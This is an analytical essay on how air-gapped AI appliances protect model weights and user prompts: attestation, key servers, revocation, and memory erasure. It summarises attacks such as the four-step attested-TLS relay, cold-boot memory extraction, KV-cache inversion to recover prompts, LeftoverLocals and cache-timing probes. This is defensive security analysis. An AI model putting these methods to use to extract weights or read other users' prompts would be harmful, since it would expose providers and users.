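A GPU alone cannot protect a model, because the software that feeds it runs on the CPU. If a key server checked only the GPUs, an administrator could attach genuine GPUs in confidential mode to an ordinary virtual machine. The GPUs would pass the check, and the server would send the key to ordinary memory, where the administrator could read it. If the server checked only the CPU, the weights might be loaded onto a GPU with confidential mode switched off.

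Intel recommends composite attestation. Its service checks the CPU's evidence, forwards NVIDIA the evidence from up to eight GPUs, and combines the results into one signed token.

Even then, the CPU's evidence could come from one machine and the GPU's from another. A shared nonce shows that both are new, but an attacker can forward the nonce to a GPU in another machine. The approved guest image prevents this because its driver controls the encrypted link to the GPU. According to an ACM Queue article about the H100, the virtual machine must confirm that a GPU is a genuine NVIDIA product and that NVIDIA has not revoked it before using it for confidential work. The CPU's report shows that the approved image is running. If the image works as intended, the GPU that passed the check is the one that receives the weights.

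### Who holds the key behind an air gap?

If the machine is connected, the provider can run the verifier and the key server itself. An air-gapped machine cannot reach the provider's servers, so the verifier, key server and reference values all have to be in the customer's building, which leaves the key with the customer even though it is meant to keep the customer from accessing the weights.

In NVIDIA's reference implementation, which uses Fortanix's key-management software, the provider controls the policy for the model key, while the customer controls the infrastructure and its availability. But NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* lists a compromised key-release administrator among the threats the design does not cover. This gap is serious for an appliance because, if the customer's staff can edit the reference values, they can approve their own altered image and receive the key without attacking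 any chip.

The provider has to keep the customer out of that role. It could keep the administrator's credentials to itself and put the key in a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that stores keys. The program that enforces the policy needs the same protection, or the customer can alter it to approve every request. Even with these protections, the customer has a second machine to attack, and it holds a secret that unlocks the whole model. NVIDIA leaves the exact division of control to each installation. Public descriptions of the air-gapped Gemini appliance don't make clear who controls its key server, though this matters about as much as the choice of chips.

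#### Bringing in revocations by hand

When a chip maker discovers a flaw, it can revoke the affected certificates, but an air-gapped verifier has no record of the revocation until someone brings in an updated list. Anjuna's *Verifying AMD SEV-SNP attestation in an air-gapped environment* describes the procedure for one vendor's software. Staff download the chip's certificates and AMD's revocation list on a connected computer and carry them to the isolated site. The software rejects a list that AMD did not sign, that is older than the stored one, or that has expired. By default, it also stops accepting a list after 24 hours. Staff at an offline site have to bring in a new list within whatever limit the site sets, or turn the limit off and rely on AMD's expiry date.

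Attesting NVIDIA's GPUs depends more on a network connection. NVIDIA's *Attestation using Local Verifier* describes a verifier that makes the comparison on site but still uses NVIDIA's online services for reference values and revocation status. For air-gapped sites, NVIDIA's *Customer-Managed Attestation* describes Trust Outpost, software that keeps copies of both on the premises.

A stored copy of a revocation reply is weaker evidence than a live reply. In Intel's sample, the verifier included a fresh random number in its revocation query, and NVIDIA's reply contained the same number. A reply saved earlier could not contain it. An offline verifier presumably has to accept a reply that was true when fetched but may since have become false.

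#### When the data is out of date

NVIDIA specifies that the key must be withheld if data is missing or expired. This is safer for the provider, but it can stop a customer's service. In Intel's sample, the certificates behind the reference values expire in October and December 2027. If a site never refreshed its copies and its verifier enforced those dates, the model would not start after a reboot once the certificates had expired. Anjuna documents an emergency override that suspends revocation checks, and a hospital whose server was down would be tempted to use it. On an appliance, the provider would have to prevent the customer from using that override.

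Unlike an ordinary administrator, an owner who wants the weights would keep the vulnerable firmware, wait for someone to publish an attack on it, and block the new revocation list. The verifier would accept the machine until the old list expired. This expiry works only if the verifier's clock is trustworthy, because anyone who can set the clock back can keep an old list valid.

Short expiry periods leave less time for this, but they require frequent deliveries and make an accidental shutdown more likely. A limit of a few weeks might be tolerable for a bank with staff on site, but probably not for a remote research station.

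Withdrawing the key altogether has the same difficulty. NVIDIA's tests require that the model fail to start once the provider has disabled its key. Behind an air gap, the instruction to disable the key has to reach the key server through people the provider may no longer trust. A machine already running has the decrypted weights in memory and could keep using them until it restarts, unless its software requires regular new checks.

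### OPAQUE's Weight Custody Manifest

NVIDIA's design does not prescribe a key manager, and each vendor can express the conditions for releasing the key in its own way. In September 2026, the confidential-computing company OPAQUE published an open standard for this step, the Weight Custody Manifest. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* that it consists of a draft specification, a Python toolkit and a public test suite.

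The model's developer approves the conditions under which the weights may be decrypted, and can withdraw access later if the conditions change. The exchange resembles NVIDIA's, though NVIDIA's summary omits how the model key is protected in transit. The protected software supplies a transport key, and the hardware's evidence covers that key, the one-time challenge and the software's measurement. The key server then encrypts the model key so that only the holder of the matching private key can decrypt it.

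Like NVIDIA's reference architecture, WCM is meant to protect the model from the customer. OPAQUE's Imran Siddique overstated its novelty when he said that existing products protect the customer from the model, whereas "WCM protects the model from the customer". WCM's more useful contribution is a public format that different developers and hardware vendors could share, with tests that anyone can run.

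The suite has 91 tests at four levels (32, 37, 12 and 10). They check the protocol's logic using synthetic evidence and made-up certificate roots, and they skip the cryptographic verification of GPUs. The public demonstration runs the key server and the protected software in one ordinary Python process with a placeholder key. Passing all 91 tests therefore shows that the code follows the protocol, but not whether a particular server is secure.

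OPAQUE says it also ran the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on separate AMD and Intel servers in Microsoft's and Google's clouds. This is better evidence, but it comes from the vendor, and the cloud machines' owners were not trying to break in. OPAQUE also concedes that a valid signature looks the same whether it comes from an authorised chip or from an attacker who has extracted the chip's key.

### Genuine evidence from the wrong machine

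A genuine, new attestation report can still describe a different machine from the one at the other end of the connection. Many systems try to prevent this with attested TLS, which combines attestation with TLS, the protocol that secures web traffic. The server sends its report during the handshake, while the connection is being set up.

Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet (2026), in *Intra-handshake.fail (CVE-2026-33697)*, examined seven ways of tying the report to the connection. They used ProVerif, a program that searches a mathematical model of a protocol for attacks, and found that none of the seven reliably prevented a relay attack. In its simplest form, the attack has four steps:

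1. A client connects to the attacker's machine, believing it to be the protected server, and sends a nonce.
2. The attacker forwards the nonce to a genuine protected server.
3. The genuine server returns a signed report containing the nonce.
4. The attacker passes the report to the client, which accepts it and encrypts its data for the attacker.

TLS produces its keys in stages, and the key that encrypts the client's data depends on the whole handshake up to the server's last message. An attestation report sent during the handshake comes too early to include that key, so it can refer only to earlier values. At that point, the client has not yet confirmed the server's identity.

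The researchers named Meta's WhatsApp system, Edgeless Systems' Contrast and the AI platform Cocos AI as vulnerable. The finding about Meta conflicts with the earlier audit by Trail of Bits, which reported that Meta had solved the replay problem by including the client's random TLS number in every report. Since the number changes with each connection, this seems to rule out old reports, but it does not stop an attacker from immediately forwarding the number to a genuine server.

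#### How hard is the attack?

If the attestation report contains only the client's number, the attacker only has to forward messages. If it also contains the server's public key, as in Cocos AI, the attacker needs the matching private key. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-33697 Detail*, the entry in the US government's vulnerability database, an attacker would first have to extract that key through physical access, a side channel or a flaw in how the processor executes code. The entry covers Cocos AI versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2 on both AMD and Intel hardware. No patch existed when the entry appeared in March 2026. OSV's *CVE-2026-33697* (2026) rates the severity 7.5 out of 10 and the attack complexity high.

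Some press coverage went further than this. SC Media summarised the finding under the headline *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026), which could apply to attestation in general. Van Lare (2026), in *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real*, objected that the researchers had broken one way of using attestation, not the hardware or the signed reports. Van Lare is a vice president at Anjuna, which sells a competing approach. That approach checks each machine before any session exists, gives a shared secret only to machines that pass, and builds the private connection from that secret.

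Van Lare is right about where the flaw is. The proposed remedy works against an attacker who only forwards messages, because that attacker never gets the secret. It is less convincing against one who can extract keys from a genuine machine, since the shared secret sits in the same protected memory as the TLS key did. The secret also has to reach the right machine, which requires securely tying its delivery to the attestation report.

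Sardar and colleagues favour sending the report after the handshake, when the final key exists. As of April 2026, Sardar knew of no attacks on that method (*Formal Analysis of Attested TLS*, 2026). The Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets the internet's technical standards, now has a working group on the problem, and the group's charter requires formal analysis. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) proposes a different fix for existing programs, called TLSLatch. It verifies that the server's current TLS key material originated inside the protected machine, and holds back the client's data until the check succeeds.

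#### Consequences for an appliance

Relaying is a greater danger to prompts than to weights. If the key server seals the model key to a transport key that never leaves the protected machine, a relay carries only ciphertext. An attacker who can extract the transport key from memory could probably extract the model key the same way, without a relay. But if a user's software relies on one of the vulnerable methods, an operator could divert the user's connection to another machine and read what they type.

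Diversion could still help a thief who has broken into one genuine server and wants a key intended for another. *TEE Anchor* (2026) proposes that machines also prove which organisation they belong to, so that clients can refuse those in places where physical attacks are feasible. This suits a cloud company with guarded data centres but does little for an appliance, because the organisation that holds it is itself the suspect. A provider could instead release each key only to particular chips, since every GPU in Intel's sample has its own identifier. A thief could then not use a compromised server in one country to obtain the key for a server in another, but could still extract the compromised server's own key.

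### What a passing report leaves open

A passing attestation report shows that particular genuine chips started specific software in an approved configuration, but it does not show where the chips are. If an owner moved an air-gapped appliance and its key server to another country, every measurement would stay the same.

The report also describes only the program's state at launch, though the program may run for months. If somebody exploits a bug in the approved program, its measurement doesn't change. The measurement may also leave out things that affect the program. Trail of Bits found that WhatsApp's system loaded some of its configuration after the measurement, which could have let an attacker inject code into an approved program. The measurement also left out tables that describe the machine's hardware, so a hostile host could have presented fake devices and used them to read memory.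 These were among the 28 problems found in the audit, eight of them severe.

A measurement lets the customer confirm that the running image is the one the provider registered and that it has not changed since last month, but the customer cannot tell from it what the image does. NVIDIA states that its design does not protect against a malicious image from the provider or an application that logs prompts.

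NVIDIA argues that the parties do not normally need to read each other's source code. They can instead agree on signed software, permitted network connections and rules for logging. For sensitive uses, it suggests a source review, an outside audit, a list of the software's components or a reproducible build. With a reproducible build, an auditor compiles the source code independently and gets a file identical to the provider's, and therefore the same measurement. The customer then knows which source code is running, and the auditor can check it for hidden logging.

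According to the blog Unmitigated Risk, Apple publishes every production build of Private Cloud Compute, its service for running AI requests from Apple devices, in a public log. Users' devices connect only to servers whose measurements match a build in the log, which makes it hard to give one customer a special version without leaving a trace. A frontier developer may hesitate to publish the software that runs its best model, because the code could reveal how the model is built, but it could show the code to an auditor under a confidentiality agreement.

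It is unclear whether Google offers any of this to buyers of the Gemini appliance. Without it, buyers depend on the air gap. If the software secretly recorded prompts, they would stay in the building only until someone connected the machine to a network or sent it back for repair with its drives inside.

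## What does keeping the model only in volatile memory achieve?

Once the key server releases the key, the confidential virtual machine decrypts the weights and holds them in memory for as long as it runs. Driggers told VentureBeat that the Gemini appliance keeps them nowhere else: "As soon as the power is off, the model is gone." If so, erasing the model doesn't depend on software working properly, because the memory loses its contents when it loses power.

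Three different designs would fit a looser version of this claim, that nobody can read the model once the power is off.

| Design | What the unplugged machine contains | What it needs to start the model again |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypted weights on the drives, key in a security chip | Ciphertext and a locked-up key | Nothing from outside |
| Encrypted weights on the drives, key only in memory | Ciphertext | The key, from a key server |
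| No stored copy | Neither weights nor key | The whole model, and its key |

If the drives hold only encrypted weights and the key exists only in memory, a thief who takes the drives gets perhaps a terabyte of ciphertext. As long as the key is truly lost, the ciphertext reveals little more than the model's size, because a 256-bit AES key has 2^256 possible values, too many to guess. A key stored in a security chip gives the same secrecy only if someone erases it first. Otherwise, the secrecy depends on how well the chip resists attack.

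Making sure the key is truly lost takes some care, because operating systems sometimes write parts of memory to disk, for example when they run short of memory or crash. NVIDIA's *CVM Image and Model Lifecycle*, part of its reference architecture, requires any temporary readable files to stay in the virtual machine's own protected storage, and the system cleans them up at shutdown. A sudden power cut prevents this clean-up, so the storage also needs to be encrypted with a key that is lost when the power goes off.

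The key server also has a copy of the key. A thief who takes a machine's stored ciphertext can keep it for years and decrypt it if the key ever leaks. The provider can limit the damage by encrypting each machine's copy of the model under a different key, but only a machine with no stored copy avoids the problem entirely.

### What the evidence suggests about Gemini

Taken literally, Driggers's description means that the appliance has no stored copy of the model, which is hard to reconcile with another part of the interview. For customers who can never connect their machine to an outside network, Cirrascale offers to replace the whole server when Google releases a new model. The old server is unplugged and purged, and "a new server will show up with a new version of the model". A server could only arrive with a model in volatile memory if it stayed powered throughout the journey. This is not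 realistic, since the machine that Google Cloud specifies for its connected product weighs 113 kilograms and can draw 11 kilowatts. Either the model travels on the server's drives, presumably encrypted, or a technician brings it separately and loads it on site. Only the second option would allow a machine with no stored copy.

Google's documentation for the connected product also suggests, less directly, that the model is kept in encrypted storage. The firewall rules include "model downloads", but Google doesn't state where the downloaded files go. If the machine kept no copy, it would have to download the model again whenever its virtual machines restarted, including after any loss of contact with Google that lasted more than 30 minutes. A one-terabyte model would take more than two hours to download over the slowest permitted connection. A local encrypted copy would avoid this wait, so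 the machine probably keeps one. The argument is weaker if the model is much smaller than a terabyte, as Gemini 2.5 Flash may be.

The parts list also suggests that the drives don't hold readable weights. It requires self-encrypting drives and a Dell service plan called "Keep Your Hard Drive", under which the customer keeps any drive that fails instead of returning it to Dell. The plan protects the customer's data, but it also leaves old drives with the customer, and Google wants to keep the weights from the customer. Google would be unlikely to require the plan if the weights could be read from those drives.

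NVIDIA's reference architecture lets the provider put encrypted weights inside the virtual machine's image, on separate encrypted storage, or on a server from which the machine fetches them after it starts. The Gemini appliance most likely does something similar, keeping the decrypted weights only in memory and an encrypted copy on its drives. If so, Driggers's statement is true of the decrypted weights but not of the encrypted copy.

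### Loading a terabyte

A customer who accepts an occasional connection can get a new model without replacing the server. Driggers said that the appliance has to connect to Google to load the new version, but that it can use a private line instead of the public internet. The time this takes is the size of the model in bits divided by the speed of the link. For one terabyte at 10 gigabits per second:

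8 × 10¹² bits ÷ 10¹⁰ bits per second = 800 seconds

This is a little over 13 minutes. Real transfers are somewhat slower because network protocols use part of the capacity and a long-distance line rarely runs at full speed throughout.

| Link speed | Time for one terabyte | Where the figure applies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 2 hours 13 minutes | Slowest download link that Google permits for the connected product |
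| 10 gigabits per second | 13 minutes | A fast private line |
| 100 gigabits per second | 80 seconds | The documented server's own network ports |

The connection is therefore short, but the machine isn't air-gapped while connected. A cautious customer would have to trust that the software sends only what the update requires, or inspect traffic that is probably encrypted. Replacing the server avoids this, but every new version then requires delivering a new machine and taking the old one away. Somebody could steal a server on either journey, although it would be unplugged.

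Carrying only an encrypted drive to the site would be cheaper than replacing a 113-kilogram server. NVIDIA's design would allow this, since the host handles only ciphertext. Driggers did not mention this option. Perhaps Cirrascale prefers a full replacement because it also renews the firmware and lets staff examine the old machine, or perhaps the company has not described everything it offers.

### A power cut at an isolated site

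After a power cut, an air-gapped site can restart the model by itself only if a complete copy of the weights and a key to decrypt it survive somewhere in the building. If the weights really are stored only in volatile memory and nobody keeps a copy nearby, accidentally unplugging the server puts it out of service until someone sets up a private connection or delivers another machine. For a remote research station, that could take weeks.

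With encrypted weights on the drives and a key server on site, the interruption after a power cut could last minutes. A modern server drive reads several gigabytes per second, so it would load a terabyte in a few minutes, and the machine also has to start and pass attestation. But the key server's own secret must survive the power cut, so it has to be in non-volatile storage. The customer's building then contains both things a thief needs, the encrypted weights and the key server's secret, although in separate and protected places. The provider has to choose between quick recovery and keeping nothing on site that could restore the model.

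Recovery can still fail, because NVIDIA requires the model to stay locked if the key server doesn't come back. NVIDIA's *Operations and Failure Handling* lets the operator relaunch or replace the virtual machine in an emergency, but doesn't give them the keys. If a repair changes a measured component, the provider has to approve the new measurement first, and if the appliance is air-gapped, someone has to carry that approval in by hand.

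Backup power can keep the model in memory during a blackout. The server in Google's documentation has six power supplies in two groups of three, so it can keep running if one of its two electrical feeds fails. Running it at full load through a one-hour blackout would take at least 11 kilowatt-hours of battery capacity, and more for cooling. A bank can afford this, but a site that relies on backup power to avoid a long outage has to maintain it properly.

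### Why memory does not forget at once

DRAM, the type of memory used in almost all computers, does not lose its data quite as soon as the power goes, although Dell's *Statement of Volatility* (2018) for one of its rack-mounted workstations assures customers that volatile components lose their data "immediately".

A DRAM cell stores a bit as electric charge on a capacitor. The charge leaks, so the computer has to recharge, or refresh, each cell many times a second. According to *Improving DRAM Performance, Reliability, and Security by Rigorously Understanding Intrinsic DRAM Operation* (2023), the typical refresh interval is 64 or 32 milliseconds, but most cells keep their data for much longer. Manufacturers choose a short interval because even rare errors would cause trouble in normal use, whereas an attacker can tolerate many more errors.

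In *Lest We Remember* (2008), Halderman, Schoen and colleagues measured how long data stays in memory after the refresh or the power is cut. They filled the memory of six computers, made between 1999 and 2007, with a known pattern and counted the wrong bits after the cut. At normal operating temperatures, the data took between about 2.5 and 35 seconds to disappear completely, depending on the machine. Newer memory tended to lose data faster.

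Cooling the chips made a large difference. The researchers cooled the memory chips of four machines to about −50 °C by spraying them with liquid from an upside-down can of compressed-air duster. The table gives the longest test for each machine. Memory that has lost all its data shows only about 50% wrong bits, because half the bits match the stored pattern by chance.

| Memory | Time without power | Wrong bits at operating temperature | Wrong bits at −50 °C |
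|---|---|---|---|
| SDRAM, 1999 | 5 minutes | 50% | 0.000095% |
| DDR, 2001 | 10 minutes | 50% | 0.000036% |
| DDR, 2003 | 6 minutes | 42% | 0.00144% |
| DDR2, 2006 | 80 seconds | 50% | 0.18% |

Only 0.17% of the bits in the test region changed after a memory module from the oldest machine spent an hour in liquid nitrogen.

These results make a cold-boot attack possible. The attacker cools the memory modules while the computer is running, cuts the power, moves the modules to another computer and starts a tiny program there that copies their contents. The move must be quick, but once the second computer begins to refresh the memory, the decay stops and the attacker can spend hours copying. Many servers erase their memory when they start, which stops an attacker who restarts the same machine, but an attacker who moves the modules can use a computer that doesn't erase its memory.

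Halderman and colleagues used the method to break several disk-encryption products, including Microsoft's BitLocker. Encryption keys are a convenient target because programs usually store each key beside a longer set of values calculated from it, and those values work like an error-correcting code. The researchers could reconstruct nearly any 128-bit AES key within seconds when 10% of the bits had decayed.

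Weights have no such redundancy. If an attacker recovers 99.9% of the bits, about 1.6% of 16-bit weights contain at least one error, and some of those would be far from their correct values. The model might still be usable after some repair. *DeepFreeze* (2021) showed that an attacker could recover a small machine-learning model from a Raspberry Pi with high fidelity. If the drives hold an encrypted copy of a frontier model, though, an attacker could much more easily recover the 32-byte key and decrypt a perfect copy. The software can make this harder by erasing the key from memory as soon as it has loaded the weights.

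### Scrambled memory and encrypted memory

Memory chips have changed a lot since 2008. 3mdeb's *Conclusions from RAM data remanence tests* (2025) covers consumer DDR4 and DDR5 modules, which lack the error correction that servers use. The firm found that at room temperature, an attacker is unlikely to recover anything useful from most of these modules ten seconds after shutdown, although some hold data for longer. These figures don't cover cooled memory, and they may not apply exactly to Google's documented server, which has sixteen server-type DDR5 modules.

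In newer processors, the memory controller scrambles data before sending it to memory by XORing it with a pseudorandom stream of bits, mainly because long runs of identical bits cause electrical interference. This makes a copied memory image look like noise, but it is weak as encryption because memory contains many zeros, and wherever the original data is all zeros, the stored bits are the stream itself.

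*Lest We Forget* (Bauer, Gruhn and Freiling, 2016) showed that a complete image of DDR3 memory could be unscrambled with at most 128 bytes of known data, and reduced this to 50 bytes by using mathematical relationships within the scrambling stream. *Cold Boot Attacks are Still Hot* (Yitbarek, Aga and colleagues, 2017) showed that the improved scramblers for DDR4 did not stop cold boot attacks either.

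Full memory encryption, as in a confidential virtual machine, stops an attack that relies on freezing the memory modules and moving them. The attacker gets a nearly perfect copy of the ciphertext, but the key is lost when the processor loses power. Putting the modules back doesn't help because the next virtual machine gets a new key. Deterministic encryption reveals repetitions, but they are of little use here because the attacker has only one snapshot to examine.

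The attacker could try to preserve the processor's own memory instead. *SRAM*, the type of memory inside processors, also loses its contents without power, but *SRAM Has No Chill* describes an attack called Volt Boot that preserves them without cooling. Different parts of a chip often have separate power supplies, so an attacker can keep the memory powered while the rest of the chip loses power. The paper concerns embedded systems, which are much simpler than an Intel server processor, and doesn't show that anyone can extract a TDX key this way. It does show that storing data on the chip doesn't guarantee that the data disappears at power-off, so a manufacturer has to ensure that separately.

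### Memory sealed in the GPU package

The GPU's high-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a more interesting target because it holds the weights, most likely in plaintext. HBM is made of DRAM, so its cells must also keep their charge for some time after the power is cut. How long is uncertain, because Halderman, Bauer, Yitbarek and 3mdeb all worked with the main memory of ordinary computers. HBM has a different structure and sits beside a processor that draws up to 700 watts. Heat makes charge leak faster, so data in a GPU that has just been working would probably decay sooner than data in a cool memory module.

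The attacker also can't unplug HBM and move it to another computer. For memory stacked inside a chip package, *DeepFreeze* points to leaving the memory in place and exploiting a weakness in how the device starts. On a GPU, the attacker would cool the package through its metal lid, interrupt the power very briefly and restart with software that reads the old contents. The GPU's firmware can prevent this by erasing the memory before other software can use it, and by refusing to run altered firmware. The attack would therefore need a flaw in NVIDIA's start-up code as well as good timing. Cutting into the package after the power has gone is even less promising, because the attacker would have to keep the whole assembly extremely cold throughout.

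### Stolen drives, resold servers and running machines

Volatile memory helps most against people who get the hardware after it has been off for a while. A technician who takes a failed drive, a company that buys the server second-hand, or a gang that steals it from a lorry will find no readable weights. Nobody has to wipe the model before selling the machine, a step that owners often forget and that an owner who wants the weights would deliberately skip. Only a leftover key could undo this protection. The flash chips that store a server's firmware are far too small for the weights, but they can easily hold a 32-byte key.

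A thief who unplugs a running server has seconds to recover what is in memory, or minutes if the memory is cooled. Memory encryption makes the contents of main memory useless even to a thief who recovers them in time, so the GPUs are the only plausible target.

Volatile memory gives no protection while the machine runs. The memory controller keeps refreshing the cells, so the weights stay there for months if nobody restarts the server. An owner who wants to copy them has no reason to turn the server off. Confidential computing has to keep that owner out, but researchers have attacked it on live machines. In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD acknowledged that a device on the memory bus compromised encrypted data during operation, and said it planned no fix because SEV-SNP does not cover physical attacks.

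## What happens to prompts and answers when a session ends?

A running appliance holds its users' conversations in memory along with the weights. Driggers told VentureBeat that a conversation's caches clear automatically: "once that session's over, they're gone." Cutting the power would also clear them, but in normal use the software has to do it.

### What one conversation leaves behind

A session leaves the user's prompt, any attached files and the model's answer in main memory. NVIDIA's reference architecture also lists the model's intermediate results, data about the request, and the KV cache, which is by far the largest item.

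For each token of a conversation, every layer of a language model computes two lists of numbers, a key and a value. To produce the next token, the model uses the keys to determine which earlier tokens are relevant and combines their values. Recomputing the keys and values for every new token would be very slow, so the server keeps them in GPU memory, in a store called the KV cache.

Take a model with 80 layers, each with 8 key-value heads (parallel sets of keys and values) of 128 numbers. If each number takes 16 bits, or 2 bytes, the cache needs:

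2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 bytes = 327,680 bytes per token

The 2 at the front is there because each token has both a key and a value. A conversation of 100,000 tokens, about the length of a novel, therefore takes up about 33 gigabytes, while its text would fit in about 400 kilobytes. These dimensions are typical of open models with around 70 billion weights, but Gemini's dimensions are not public.

### From the cache back to the text

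The KV cache looks like meaningless numbers, but someone who also has the model's weights can turn it back into text. Luo, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *Shadow in the Cache*, did this with 1,000 real chatbot conversations and small open models of one to eight billion weights. Their most effective method rebuilds the prompt one token at a time:

1. The attacker runs their own copy of the model on the text recovered so far and lists the likely next tokens.
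2. For each candidate, the model computes the cache entry that this token would produce.
3. The attacker compares these entries with the stolen one. The right token's entry is far closer than the others.
4. The attacker adds that token to the text and moves on to the next position.

The cache of a single layer was enough to recover prompts. A simple rule for what counted as a match recovered only part of the text. A rule based on how close correct matches came on known text recovered the prompts almost perfectly from all five models for which the attack used the exact weights. The method still partly worked on a retrained model when it had only the original model's weights, but it failed completely when it used LLaMA-7B's weights on a cache from LLaMA-2-7B.

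A customer's administrator would therefore find a stolen Gemini cache hard to read, because the administrator doesn't have Gemini's weights. Google has them, as would anyone who stole them. A thief who copied caches could decode them years later if the weights leaked.

Luo and colleagues also tried loading a stolen cache into the model and asking it to repeat the previous content. The model usually returned only the gist, but on an appliance this attack might not require a copy of the weights. If the server stored caches on an unprotected drive and later reloaded them without checking where they came from, an administrator might be able to load a colleague's cache into their own session. Luo and colleagues write that high-throughput services move caches out of the trusted execution environment for speed. NVIDIA's architecture requires the KV cache to stay inside the protected boundary. Google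 does not appear to have published how Gemini's serving software handles caches.

### Freeing, overwriting and discarding the key

"Clearing" a cache can mean three things. The software can mark the memory as free, which changes an entry in a list and leaves the data in place until something else overwrites it. It can overwrite the data with zeros. Or, if the data is encrypted, it can discard the key, which makes every copy of the ciphertext unreadable at once.

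Serving software often marks the memory as free without erasing it, because the server can reuse an old cache to skip computation when a new prompt begins with the same text as an earlier one. vLLM, a widely used open-source program for running language models, reuses caches this way. According to vLLM's *Automatic Prefix Caching*, the program sets up all its cache blocks when it starts and puts blocks that no request is using in a queue for reuse. According to *How to adjust prefix-caching timeout*, a thread on vLLM's forum, blocks have no expiry time and keep their contents until the cache is full and a new request needs the space.

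That can take a long time on a lightly used machine. A model with 70 billion 16-bit weights would leave almost 1,000 gigabytes free on eight H200 GPUs. With the cache dimensions above, that space is enough for three million tokens, or about 1,500 conversations of 2,000 tokens each. A small office might not fill it in a day, so the morning's conversations could still be in memory in the evening.

An H200 can write about 4.8 terabytes per second to its memory, so overwriting even a 33-gigabyte cache would take only about 7 milliseconds. The main drawback is that the server could no longer reuse the cache.

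Discarding a key can't remove a single session from the GPU, which most likely holds its data in plaintext. Main memory is encrypted, but one key covers the whole virtual machine. Nertney and Mandakolathur write that the temporary keys disappear when someone shuts down the virtual machine or resets the GPU, but they don't mention the end of a chat. To delete individual sessions by discarding keys, the serving software would have to encrypt each session under its own key, which would be practical for saved conversations on a drive.

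### LeftoverLocals, and what NVIDIA clears now

*LeftoverLocals* (Trail of Bits, 2024) showed that one user of a shared computer could read another user's chatbot answers from data left in the GPU's local memory, a small, fast scratch area beside its processing units. The attacking program, which could be under ten lines long, reserved local memory and copied out whatever was already there.

On an AMD Radeon RX 7900 XT, the attacker's program got about 5.5 megabytes each time it ran, or 181 megabytes per question put to a model with seven billion weights. The attacker first used leaked fragments of weights to identify which open model the victim was running, and downloaded the same model. The attacker then only needed to capture the input to the model's last layer, about 4 kilobytes per token, and repeat the final calculation to get the word. The stolen text had a few repeated, missing or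 wrong words but was easy to follow. The researchers had replaced one routine in the victim's software with a more efficient version that kept this input in local memory, so the unmodified software would have been harder to attack.

The researchers tested 11 devices from seven manufacturers and found the leak on hardware from Apple, Qualcomm and AMD. Google found it on some GPUs from Imagination. NVIDIA and Arm said their products were unaffected, and an Intel GPU passed the test. Earlier academic work had found similar leaks on NVIDIA's GPUs, which may be why NVIDIA had already dealt with the problem.

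Vendors were slow to fix the leak. Apple corrected its newer chips, but a MacBook Air with the M2 chip was still leaking in January 2024. Qualcomm and Imagination issued patches. According to AMD's *GPU Memory Leaks*, the company began releasing a new mode in May 2024 that clears the GPU between programs and stops them from running at the same time. Some graphics cards were not due to get the mode until October 2025, and an administrator has to switch it on.

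One open-source driver for AMD's GPUs wiped local memory in a separate job after the computation, so an attacker's program could run between the two and read the data. The wipe therefore has to be part of the same uninterruptible step as the computation.

LeftoverLocals would be hard to exploit on the Gemini appliance even if its GPUs had the flaw, because an attacker has to run a program on the GPU and users can only send prompts. NVIDIA's confidential mode also clears the GPU's main memory when a program releases it. Gu and colleagues traced this process on an H100 and found that the driver sends signed commands to a security processor on the GPU, which fills the memory with zeros in chunks and then flushes the GPU's caches. The host can see these commands but can't alter them without being detected. The completion signal doesn't have this protection, so a hostile host might be able to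 interfere with it.

However, this procedure starts only when the serving program returns memory to the driver. A program like vLLM reserves its cache memory at start-up and keeps that memory until it shuts down, so NVIDIA's driver doesn't clear anything when a conversation ends. If Gemini's caches are cleared after each session, Google's serving software must be clearing them.

### "By default, they're gone"

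Driggers did not say which kind of clearing he meant. If the software overwrites the cache, the data is gone, but if it only marks the memory as free, the data stays in the machine even though users can no longer see the conversation. As a chief executive talking to a reporter, he may not have known the difference.

It is also unclear when a session ends. It could end after each answer, when the user closes the window, or after an hour without activity. VentureBeat says customers can run AI agents on the appliance around the clock. An agent that works for a week in one session would keep its prompts in memory all week, even if the appliance erased them completely at the end.

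Driggers also said that inputs "can be saved". Many customers will want this, because staff expect to return to old conversations and a bank may be legally required to keep records of its business communications. The appliance, or software connected to it, can therefore write conversations to permanent storage, and a setting determines whether it does. It is unclear from the interview who controls the setting or whether users can see it. Cirrascale's promise to purge the servers it replaces suggests that some data may stay on the machine after sessions end, although this could be only what customers chose to save.

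Cirrascale instead promises on its product page that data never leaves the customer's infrastructure. A company could keep this promise and still store every prompt forever, because the promise only covers where the data is.

### Copies outside the session cache

Even if the appliance erases its cache perfectly, the same text usually exists elsewhere.

| Copy | Who might read it | What removes it |
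|---|---|---|
| Log written by the application | Whoever runs the log server | The customer's retention rule |
| Log at the gateway, which checks users' identity and forwards their requests | The gateway's administrator | The same, or the operator's own rule |
| Cache shared between sessions | Other users, indirectly, through response times | New data, or a restart |
| Memory that the system moved to disk | Anyone with the key to that disk | Overwriting, or loss of the key |
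| Crash dump, a copy of memory saved for debugging | Support staff at the customer or a vendor | Someone remembering to delete it |
| Chat history, e-mails and documents | The customer's staff and administrators | The customer's ordinary deletion |

Confidential computing protects crash dumps that the host takes of a confidential virtual machine, because the host gets only ciphertext. But a dump written by software inside the virtual machine can contain readable prompts, and the customer might then send the file to Google or NVIDIA for diagnosis. Logs written inside the virtual machine can also contain readable prompts.

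Shared caches leak prompts in a less obvious way, through response times. *CachePrune* (2026) describes an attacker who sends a guess at someone else's prompt and measures how quickly the server responds. A fast response suggests that the server had already cached that text because another user had sent it. Luo and colleagues consider such attacks impractical because servers typically store caches in blocks of 16 tokens, and the attacker has to guess a whole block at once. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^80 possible blocks.

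This is convincing for arbitrary text, but much office work follows templates. Suppose a hospital's software inserts a patient's name into a standard form. A colleague who knows the form only has to try the names of likely patients, which could take a few hundred guesses.

vLLM can prevent this by mixing a secret value, called a salt, into the label of each cache, so that only requests with the same salt can reuse it. Its documentation claims that this costs no performance, while *CachePrune* warns that limiting reuse to a single session removes much of the benefit of caching. Both can be right, depending on who shares a salt. If a whole department does, its members can reuse each other's caches and also spy on each other. If every user has a separate salt, the server has to process common instructions again for each of them. Salting also leaves the old data in memory.

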